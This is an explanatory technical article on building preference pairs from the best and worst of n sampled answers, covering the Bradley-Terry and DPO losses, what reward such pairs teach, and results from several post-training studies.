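# Best-of-n and worst-of-n selection: what a model learns from extreme preference pairs

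## What are best-of-n and worst-of-n pairs, and how does a model learn from them?

Best-of-n and worst-of-n selection is a way to build training data for language models, usually from a model's own answers. A developer samples n answers to one prompt, ranks them with a scorer, and keeps the highest-scoring answer (best-of-n) and the lowest-scoring one (worst-of-n) as a preference pair. Training should favour the best answer, called the chosen answer, over the worst, called the rejected answer. Developers use these pairs in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, in most cases, has been trained to imitate example conversations.

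### The pipeline

The developer samples answers from a language model, scores them, pairs them, and trains a model on the pairs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so drawing tokens at random from those probabilities can give a different answer each time. Answers are on-policy if they come from the model that the developer is about to train, or from a recent copy of it. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that produces the answers.

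The scorer can be a human, an automatic checker that compares a final result with a known solution, a reward model (a network that outputs one number for an answer), or a second language model acting as a judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic form of judging, in which the developer gives an existing model instructions, a prompt and two answers, and asks it which answer is better. Many pipelines instead have the judge grade each answer separately.

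In an invented example, a model writes five answers to the prompt "Why does the Moon always show Earth the same side?", and a judge grades each from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and complete: the Moon turns once per orbit, because tidal forces slowed its spin | 8 |
| B | Correct about the rotation, no cause given | 7 |
| C | Correct but rambling | 6 |
| D | Vague: the Moon turns "very slowly" | 3 |
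| E | Wrong: the Moon does not turn at all | 1 |

The score margin of a pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Four pairing rules are in use, and they give different pairs on this prompt.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Score margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A | E | 7 |
| Best against random | A | B, C, D or E, each with probability 1/4 | 1, 2, 5 or 7 |
| Best against a fixed point of the score distribution (here one standard deviation below the mean) | A | D | 5 |
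| Stronger model against weaker model | One answer from a larger model | One answer from a smaller model | Unknown, since nobody scores them |

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats best-against-random and best-against-worst as the two dominant ways to form preference pairs. When n = 2, both are an ordinary comparison of two answers.

The fixed-point rule selects D. The five scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.6, so one standard deviation below the mean is 2.4, and D's score is the closest to that. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) favours a point two standard deviations below the mean, estimated from 200 answers per prompt. In a pool of five, that point always selects the worst answer, because no score among five can lie more than two standard deviations below their mean. Xiao and colleagues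 therefore use the lowest-scoring of five random answers as a stand-in for that point when the pool is too small to estimate a distribution.

A stronger and a weaker model can supply the pairs without a scorer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, using size as a proxy for quality. This proxy is noisy because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. "Delta" in their title means the difference in quality between the two answers, not the quality of either one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) splits the term into the capability gap between the two models and the quality gap between their answers to a given prompt.

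Developers also combine these rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes one set of pairs in which the chosen answers come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. For another set, a judge grades answers from several models, always including weak ones, and the team rejects the worst answer. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a checker marks answers as correct or incorrect and a judge ranks them. The chosen answer is the correct one the judge ranks highest, and the rejected answer is the incorrect one it ranks lowest.

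When the best of n sampled answers is paired with the worst, a larger n makes the pair more extreme. An answer's score quantile is the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If no scores tie, the best of five sampled answers has an average quantile of 0.83 and the worst has an average of 0.17. With 200 sampled answers, the averages are 0.995 and 0.005.

### From a pair to a training signal

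To learn from pairs, a developer needs an assumption that connects "A beat E" to some underlying quantity. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one answer to another is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

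The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. The judge's grades, 8 and 1 in the example, are separate from these rewards. They determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected, and are not used after that.

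One use of the pairs is to train a reward model. The developer usually starts from a fine-tuned language model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters φ to lower the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The language model that answers users has not changed at this point. It changes in a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it writes fresh answers, the finished reward model scores them, and training moves it towards higher scores with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

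Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning stage has a known optimum: the ideal policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Solve that relation for r and the reward becomes β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

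$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x; θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
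- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer.
- $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- β is a positive constant that scales the difference. It is the same β as in the drift penalty.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ the sigmoid from above.

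The quantity inside σ is the implicit margin, the model's version of the score margin. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 1 and lowered that of answer E by 3. The implicit margin is then 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2, and the loss on the pair is 0.127. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of β times σ of the negative implicit margin. A pair in the wrong order therefore contributes much more than one the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If A's log-probability had fallen by 1 and E's by 5, the implicit margin would still be 2.

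So the same pairs can be used to train a reward model or to train the policy directly with DPO, and a finding about one does not automatically carry over to the other. The two are easy to confuse, especially because a reward model often scores the answers when pairs are picked for DPO. A reward model trained on extreme pairs learns to rank answers, and during reinforcement learning it will have to rank middling ones, even if none of its pairs contained any. DPO changes the policy's probabilities for the two answers in each pair, and because the policy uses the same parameters for all answers, the probabilities of many others change too.

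### The loss ignores the size of the win

Neither loss includes the judge's score margin. At the start of DPO, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero, a loss of 0.693, and the same weight on its update. This applies equally to A against B, which the judge scored one point apart, and A against E, which it scored seven points apart.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for reward models also ignores how much better the winner is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) works through cases in which annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the winner. When the reward model scores the chosen answer higher by 1, the loss is 0.3133 whether the annotators gave the preference a strength of 1 or 3. A variant that multiplies the loss by the strength gives 0.9399 for a strength of 3. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial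 Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 produce the same preference signal in route planning and similar problems, even though a program can calculate the exact value of every solution.

Disagreement among human labelers can recover some of the lost information. If 95 people in 100 prefer A to B, the fitted reward difference settles near 3; if 73 do, it settles near 1. A scorer with a fixed ranking prefers A every time, so its labels don't contain this information. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss then keeps falling as the learned gap widens, with no natural stopping point unless something else limits the rewards.

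Score margins can still shape training indirectly. E and B are different texts, so training on the two pairs changes the probabilities of different words. The developer can also use the margin to choose which pairs to include in the data, as current recipes do.

### Current practice, and where it came from

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (October 2026) give a full recipe in *LLM-jp-4*, the technical paper on two Japanese models trained from scratch, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model generates four answers per prompt. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, grades most answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and answers to one set of safety prompts from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When several answers tie for the lowest score, the team keeps up to two of them as rejected answers.

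Liu and colleagues then filtered the pairs by score and length. They kept a helpfulness pair only if its best answer scored above 6 and the score margin was at least 2. A safety pair needed a best score above 3 and a margin of at least 1. They also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning length instead of quality. In the Moon example, A against E easily passes the score test, but if A ran to 120 tokens and E to 40, the length filter would remove the pair even though it has the widest margin in the pool. The filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, and the team trained on them for two passes with β = 0.5.

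The rule is also used for specialised tasks. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (November 2026) uses it to train models that reframe how people explain events in their lives. It requires a score margin of at least 0.5 and filters out near-duplicates. Such recipes show that the rule is still in use, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

The convention of pairing the best answer with the worst dates from 2023 and 2024. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers per prompt and grade its own answers from 0 to 5. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discarded ties. They credit the pairing rule to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues. A few months later, in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers per prompt, ranked them with a small reward model called PairRM, and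 paired the highest-ranked with the lowest. Later experiments, including those of Xiao and colleagues, copied this set-up and its five samples.

### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about how extreme a pair should be. The *Olmo 3* team rejects the worst answer to make the delta between the chosen and rejected answers as large as possible. Xiao and colleagues got their best results when the rejected answer scored above the minimum, in pools of far more than five answers.

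They also disagree about whether the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the delta, the difference in quality between the two answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) emphasizes the chosen answer and argues that DPO has no explicit signal to raise the probability of excellent answers that are missing from the data. Geng and colleagues emphasize the delta and report gains from chosen answers no better than what the model could already write. But in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from a single combination of a stronger and a weaker model underperformed in a test on a 1-billion-parameter model.

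The remaining dispute is over how bad the rejected answer should be. A near miss such as B differs from A in one respect, so the pair isolates the flaw, but the judge may have the order wrong. With E the order is reliable, but the model may learn only what it already knows. A hard negative is a rejected answer that is difficult to tell from the chosen one, and an easy negative is one that is easy to tell apart. The difficulty can differ between the judge and the model in training. For example, the claim that the Moon does not turn is a common misconception, so a judge may mark E down at once while the model still gives it a high probability.

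## What does a pair drawn from the two extremes tell the learner?

The reward that a model should learn from unlimited data has a closed form if the scorer always ranks answers in the same order and the two members of each pair come from separate batches of samples. Real pairs depart from these conditions in ways that matter for reward models and DPO.

### How often an answer comes out best or worst

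For a given prompt, let F(y) be the score quantile of an answer y, meaning the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y, and let F₋(y) be the share that score strictly lower. If no two different answers tie, F(y) − F₋(y) is the probability that the model writes y.

The best of n samples is y when no sample scores above y and at least one sample is y. All n samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtract the cases in which all n score strictly lower, and what remains is the chance that y comes out best. The same reasoning from the other end gives the chance that it comes out worst:

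$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^n - F_-(y)^n, \qquad p_{\text{worst}}(y) = \big(1-F_-(y)\big)^n - \big(1-F(y)\big)^n$$

Suppose the model in the Moon example can write only the answers A to E, each with probability 1/5, and that n = 5. A is then the best answer drawn 67% of the time, B 25%, C 7%, D 1% and E 0.03%. The chances of being the worst are the same in reverse order.

### The ideal reward is a log ratio

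Suppose a developer takes the best answer from one batch of n and the worst answer from a second batch for the same prompt. A few pairs will be in the wrong order, because sometimes every answer in the first batch is worse than every answer in the second. With n = 5 and a large range of possible answers, this happens in one pair in 252. If the rejected answer is a single random draw, it beats the best of five in one pair in six. These reversals are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two answers are.

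Write p₊ for the distribution of chosen answers and p₋ for that of rejected ones. The data contain "A chosen, B rejected" in proportion to p₊(A)p₋(B), and the opposite pair in proportion to p₊(B)p₋(A). Among all comparisons of A with B, the share that A wins is therefore

$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)+p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(A)}{p_-(A)}-\log\frac{p_+(B)}{p_-(B)}\right)$$

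This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward of an answer equal to log(p₊/p₋). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the model holds whenever the developer draws the two members of the pair independently, and that the usual reward-model loss recovers this reward. It also shows that when the data do not fit the model, training finds the Bradley-Terry reward whose predictions lie closest to the preferences in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

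In their later paper on best-of-n data, Pukdee and colleagues substitute the order-statistic formulas into this ratio. For the Moon example, this gives the following results, with C set to zero because only differences count.

| Answer | Judge's score | Learned reward, best against random | Learned reward, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| B | 7 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
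| D | 3 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| E | 1 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

Both columns keep the judge's order, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this always happens. The ratio of an answer's chance of coming out best to its chance of appearing at all is a sum of products of F and F₋ with only positive coefficients. Both quantiles rise with the score, so this ratio rises too, while the corresponding ratio for the worst answer falls.

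The ideal reward depends only on n and on an answer's rank among the model's own answers, so it doesn't reflect the spacing between the judge's scores. The judge put B one point above C and D three points below it, yet in the last column B and D are equally far from C. If the judge had given A a 10, no entry would change.

### Why the worst answer separates the good from the excellent

A language model can write so many long answers that each one has a tiny probability. F and F₋ then almost coincide, and a single quantile u between 0 and 1 describes an answer. In this continuous case the formulas reduce to

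$$r_{\text{random}}(u) = (n-1)\log u, \qquad r_{\text{worst}}(u) = (n-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

apart from a constant. The next table gives the learned gap between two answers for n = 5, calculated from these two expressions. In every row, 9% of the model's answers lie between the two.

| Quantiles of the two answers | Gap, best against random | Gap, best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.38 | 9.6 |
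| 0.55 and 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

A gap of 0.38 means the reward model gives the better answer a 59% chance of winning, and a gap of 9.6 means a chance above 99.99%. A reward model trained on best-against-random data therefore learns to distinguish bad answers from terrible ones, but learns very little about the difference between good and excellent ones. Training on best-against-worst data improves a model's judgment most at the two extremes of quality and least in the middle.

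In the ideal target, the learner learns what excellence is mainly from the rejected answer and what to avoid mainly from the chosen one. The target differs by 9.6 between quantiles 0.90 and 0.99, and only 0.38 of that comes from the chosen side. Answers at both quantiles often come out best, so being chosen hardly distinguishes them. But relative to how often the model writes them, an answer at 0.90 comes out worst 10,000 times as often as one at 0.99.

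The figure of 9.6 holds only with unlimited data, because rejected answers very rarely fall in the top tenth. The worst of five samples lies there only if all five do, which happens once in 100,000 batches, so a data set of 150,000 pairs would contain one or two examples. The rejected answers would therefore give a reward model almost no direct evidence about the top tenth, and it would have to extrapolate from comparisons further down.

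### Pairs from one batch contain no reversals

Pipelines normally take the chosen and rejected answers from the same n candidates, so a consistent scorer never ranks the rejected answer higher. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit such data exactly, because no finite difference in reward gives a preference probability of 1. The rewards therefore need an outside limit, as described earlier.

Pukdee and colleagues show that best-against-random and best-against-worst data then lead to the same objective, which is to widen the gap between the better and the worse answer in each pair. The two rules differ only in which pairs they supply and how often. In the Moon example with n = 5, 17% of best-against-random pairs compare A with B, but only 1% of best-against-worst pairs do, because all five samples have to be A or B. Best-against-worst selection separates good answers from excellent ones well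 in the ideal case, but in practice it almost never pairs them.

If the rewards have a limit, the learned reward approaches the ideal one as n grows. Pukdee and colleagues bound the remaining difference by a constant over n − 1 for best against random, and by a constant times ρⁿ for best against worst, with ρ below 1. The second bound seems to shrink much faster, but in their proof ρ depends on how often the model writes the single best or worst possible answer, whichever is rarer. In the Moon example ρ is 0.8. If the rarer answer has a probability of one in a million, ρⁿ is still 0.999995 at n = 5, and the bound is useless at any n a developer would choose.

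The best and worst members of one batch become less dependent well before that. In the continuous case, the correlation between their quantiles is exactly 1/n, or 0.2 for five samples. But low correlation does not bring back the reversals. Without reversals, only the limit on the rewards or the end of training determines the size of the gaps.

If a developer draws the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one, as described earlier, the two answers are independent. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and the learned reward is the log of the ratio of the stronger model's probability for an answer to the weaker model's. But the ranking guarantee does not carry over, because it depended on the order-statistic formulas. An answer gets a high reward when it is much more likely under the stronger model than under the weaker one, whether or not it is better.

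### A larger n widens the gaps and thins out the comparisons

With limited data, the learned reward differs from the ideal reward by some error. The error reverses the order of two answers only if it exceeds the gap between their ideal rewards, so wider gaps make a ranking easier to learn. Pukdee and colleagues call this gap the margin and show that it grows in proportion to n. This margin is different from the score margin.

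The cost of a larger n is in connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. Let f and g be any two reward functions that the model could represent, Δf and Δg the gaps they assign to a pair, P the training pairs and Q the test pairs. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

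the smallest possible ratio of disagreement on the training pairs to disagreement on the test pairs. When λ is near zero, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on everything in the training data and still rank the test answers differently.

The five Moon answers show how coverage narrows. These shares are for best-against-worst pairs from one batch.

| n | Pairs comparing A with E | Pairs comparing A with B |
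|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 42% | 1% |
| 16 | 94% | about 1 in 2.3 million |

As n grows without limit, only the comparison of A with E is left, and the data no longer determine where B, C and D belong. Pairing the best answer with a random one loses less information. Pukdee and colleagues draw the comparisons as a graph, and for these pairs it becomes a star with the best answer at its centre. Every other answer is still compared with the best one, so the data still rank all of them through it.

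The theorems allow connectivity to collapse as n grows but don't show that it must. For a best answer paired with an independent random one, the upper bound on connectivity contains a term that does not shrink with n. For best against worst, the upper bound never falls below a fixed constant. In the paper's experiments, on synthetic data and on language-model answers, connectivity fell as n grew.

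A bound on ranking accuracy combines margin and connectivity. Its error term shrinks as n² and the number of training pairs increase, but grows as λ falls. Based on this bound, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when preference labels are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful, so that the responses saved per pair can be used to build more pairs.

The first half of that rule depends on how much work a label takes. They estimate that finding the best of n takes about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons in total. Picking the best of 16 this way takes 15 comparisons, enough to label 15 ordinary pairs. The advice makes more sense where a person can compare all the candidates at once, as with images, one of their examples.

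### Placing answers between the ones that matter

Raising n widens every gap. A developer can also widen particular gaps by changing the model that writes the candidates or by filtering its answers. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two answers as the share of the model's answers that score between them. The larger the between mass, the faster the gap between the two answers grows with n.

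The learned reward measures a response's rank among the candidates. If half of the candidates fall between a harmful answer and an acceptable one, those two answers will be far apart in quantile and therefore in reward. For safety data, the authors therefore recommend many mediocre candidates that are flawed but not dangerous. For reasoning, they recommend a model that writes many nearly correct solutions, and for general use, candidates spread widely over the middle and upper range of quality.

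Between mass doesn't measure where in the ranking the answers lie. Every row of the quantile table above has a between mass of 0.09, but under best-against-random selection the gap at the bottom is 24 times the gap at the top. A developer who wants finer distinctions among excellent answers gets little from extra candidates at the top unless the rejected answers come from the worst end.

### What the tests with reward models found

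Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on synthetic data with a known reward. Sixteen random vectors served as both prompts and answers, and a small fixed neural network defined the true reward for each answer to each prompt. They trained a network of the same design on best answers paired with independent random ones, then tested it on all possible pairs, weighted equally, over 20 random seeds.

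With few training pairs, larger n gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs on, n = 2 matched or beat every larger n, and at 131,072 pairs it led n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Pairing best answers with independent worst ones gave the same pattern. The theory predicts this crossover, but the setting suits the theory because there are only sixteen possible answers, the members are independent, and the test gives middling comparisons full weight.

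The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the candidates, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, served as the true reward. The learner was a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. A larger n again helped when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 reached the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2, although the smaller set required twice as many generated answers (32,768 versus 16,384).

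But n = 2 never beat the larger values and only matched them with enough pairs, even though measured connectivity fell as n increased, as predicted. The paper suggests that its test pairs, unlike the synthetic ones, were not spread evenly over all possible comparisons. The learner may also be part of the explanation. A linear layer on fixed features has far fewer ways to fit the extreme pairs and still get the middle responses wrong, so it may need fewer comparisons among them. A reward model with all its parameters in training might behave differently, but the paper did not test one.

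The two pairing rules were also closer in accuracy than the ideal targets would suggest. Pairing best against worst gave higher accuracy than pairing best against random when there were few pairs, and about the same accuracy when there were many. Candidates from three other models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, produced the same broad pattern with more noise.

To study between mass, Pukdee and colleagues made candidate answers in a 30-percentile-point band of the score distribution either more common or less common. They then built 512 best-against-random pairs with n = 4 and trained the same kind of reward model on them, over 10 seeds.

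- On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, adding low-scoring answers (a band centred on the 15th percentile) helped most. Removing them hurt, and adding high-scoring answers hurt substantially.
- On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, removing answers from the middle band raised accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it.
- On UltraFeedback, adding answers in the middle and upper bands lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it.

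The safety result matches the principle's prediction. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because the advice for reasoning was to have many nearly correct solutions, yet the gain came from removing middling ones. The authors attribute this to the model already being strong. Its typical answer scored about 25, the same level as the chosen answers in the test, while the rejected ones averaged about 15. The middle of the model's range therefore didn't match the middle of the test's range, and thinning it out left a larger share of candidates where they were needed. This explanation fits the principle, but a developer would have needed to know where the test pairs' scores lay before choosing the band.

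The GSM8K test also depended on the scorer. Each test pair combined a random correct solution with the incorrect one that the scorer rated highest, and the scorer often rated wrong solutions above right ones. The authors kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher, which removed the cases where the scorer and the answer key disagreed.

### From the reward to the policy

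DPO uses the same loss, with β·h(y) in the place of the reward, where h is the log-probability ratio defined earlier. Setting β·h(y) equal to the ideal log ratio gives the policy that DPO would reach with independent members and unlimited data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves this as a theorem:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

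With β = 1 and rejected answers drawn from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel, and the optimum is the distribution of the chosen answers. A model trained on best-against-random pairs would then write answers as good as the best of n in one attempt. But the paper reports that β usually lies between 0.03 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is usually between about 10 and 33, which changes the optimum substantially.

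With n = 5 and β = 0.1 in the continuous case, the optimum for best against random multiplies the reference probability of an answer at quantile u by u⁴⁰, apart from a constant. This is the best-of-41 distribution, so the developer sampled five answers but set a target that corresponds to sampling 41. The multiplier for an answer at quantile 0.99 is 45 times the multiplier for one at 0.90.

For best against worst, the multiplier is (u/(1−u))⁴⁰, and the factor of 45 becomes about 4.5 × 10⁴¹. The total weight near u = 1 is infinite, so no spread-out optimum exists and all the probability moves to the single top-scoring answer. This happens whenever β is at most n − 1, which includes every β mentioned so far. Even the LLM-jp-4 recipe, with a comparatively high β of 0.5 and four samples per prompt, is well below the limit of 3.

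No training run gets near this point, because developers stop after a few passes over the data and the policy cannot adjust each answer's probability separately. Pairs from one batch have no finite optimum at all. The formula still shows that when the pairs are this extreme, β alone will not keep a model at a moderate distance from the reference, so the length of training and the learning rate have to limit how far it moves.

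*What Matters in Data for DPO?* draws a different lesson from the same ratio. It argues that two very different sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen answers are rare, and its experiments mostly found small effects from changing the rejected answer. The argument is sound under that condition, but random and worst-of-n rejected answers differ at the top of the range, where chosen answers are common, and the ideal policies there are far apart. If the two rules perform alike in practice, this is probably because top answers are rarely rejected in the data.

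### Aiming at the best-of-n distribution itself

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, chose a target policy first and derived the loss from it. The target is the best-of-n distribution, which multiplies an answer's reference probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Gui and colleagues preferred the best-of-n distribution because its win rate against the reference model is within one percentage point of the highest that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A best-of-n answer beats a random reference answer with probability n/(n+1), or 83% for n = 5. The distribution's KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n−1)/n, or 0.81 for n = 5. Gui and colleagues also describe best-of-n as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with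 a transformed reward. As the formula above shows, the logarithm of the answer's quantile replaces its score.

DPO on best-against-worst pairs cannot reach this target at any β, because the factor of 1−u never drops out. Gui and colleagues used a different loss on the same pairs, known as IPO, which asks for a specific gap instead of an ever wider one:

$$\Big(h(y^+)-h(y^-)-\frac{1}{2\beta_n}\Big)^2, \qquad \beta_n=\frac{1}{2(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}1/k}$$

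The target determines βₙ. Under the best-of-n policy, h(y) is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the log quantiles of the best and worst of n samples differ on average by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). For n = 5, the average gap in h is 4 × 2.083 = 8.33, so β₅ is 0.06. For n = 8, the gap is 18.2 and β₈ is about 0.028. These values are for the squared loss and would not have the same effect in DPO.

The match holds only on average. Under the best-of-5 policy, a pair at quantiles 0.99 and 0.30 has a gap of 4.8, and a pair at 0.80 and 0.02 has a gap of 14.8. The squared loss pulls both towards 8.33. The best-of-n policy therefore does not exactly minimise this loss, as a direct calculation for n = 2 confirms, although Gui and colleagues present it as the minimum. The loss pushes the policy towards the right average gap but a somewhat different shape.

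The paper also reports a second weakness. Like DPO's loss, this one controls only the relative probability of the two answers, so training can make both less likely. In the paper's experiments, the lost probability tended to shift to very long answers. The paper therefore adds a second term, supervised training on the best-of-n answers, with a weight of 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally to the total loss. The best-of-n policy exactly minimizes the supervised term. *BOND*, a method published in 2025, also trains toward the best-of-n policy, but by distribution matching, with a divergence that combines both directions of KL.

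Gui and colleagues tested their combined method on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with n = 8, on dialogue and summarisation. Supervised training on the best answers alone barely improved on the reference model. The squared loss on best and worst pairs made much better use of the data, and the combination did better than either, with a win rate of around 85% in the dialogue examples they print. When they tuned DPO or the plain squared loss to a similar win rate, answers became nearly twice as long as before. The other values of β they tried in the combined loss gave either clearly lower win rates or a larger change in length than the calculated value did.

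The experiment used the same reward model to rank the training samples and to compute the win rates, so it shows how closely a policy can approach best-of-n by that model's standard. It did not test whether human readers would have preferred the answers.

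## Does it help to draw more samples and take more extreme pairs?

Drawing more samples helps at first, both for reward models and for DPO. For DPO, the gains from best-against-worst pairs seem to run out between 5 and 20 samples per prompt. In the main study that drew hundreds of samples per prompt, the chosen answers remained useful, but the very lowest-scoring answers made poor rejected answers.

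### Early results favoured the extremes

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used best and worst candidates to train reward models. They first trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled data set. A language model then wrote 64 answers to each prompt from the other half, and the preference model compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the best and the worst. Finally, they trained a new reward model on equal shares of human pairs and these synthetic pairs.

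The table gives their results for 11-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the summary that the reward model scores highest out of 64 beats a single sampled summary, according to a separate judge trained on held-out human preferences.

| Training data | Accuracy on human preferences | Win rate of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
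| The same, plus better against worse of 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Extreme selection probably worked here because it made the labels more reliable. The preference model agreed with human labels only 72.5% of the time, so with two samples it put many pairs in the wrong order, and training on them was slightly harmful. When Pace and colleagues checked the pairs with GPT-4, the share in the right order rose with n. They also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the chance of a correct label approaches at least 1 − 2ε as n grows, which is 80% when ε is 0.1. The proof assumes that the language model can write some pair of answers whose true order is certain.

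Pace and colleagues found that the reward model kept improving up to n = 64, the largest value they tried. They warned that a larger n could start to select answers that exploit the preference model's mistakes. The selected summaries also became less typical of the language model's output as n grew, although they remained far more typical of it than the summaries in the human data.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared pairing rules for DPO. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older model. The first three rows below use prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The last three use prompts from the question-answering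 data set WebGPT and a reward model trained on less data.

| Prompts | Pairing rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| Anthropic | Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Anthropic | All pairs above a score margin of 1.7 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| WebGPT | Best against worst | 12,193 | 5.24 | 69.2% |
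| WebGPT | Best against random | 12,193 | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| WebGPT | All pairs above a score margin of 1.7 | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.3% |

The AlpacaEval win rates have standard errors of about 2.6 points, which are too large to show a difference between best-against-worst and best-against-random. The evidence for rejecting the worst answer rather than a random one therefore comes from MT-Bench, where best-against-random scored slightly below the starting model's 5.12 both times. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random rejected answer is sometimes a good one, which makes the training signal noisy.

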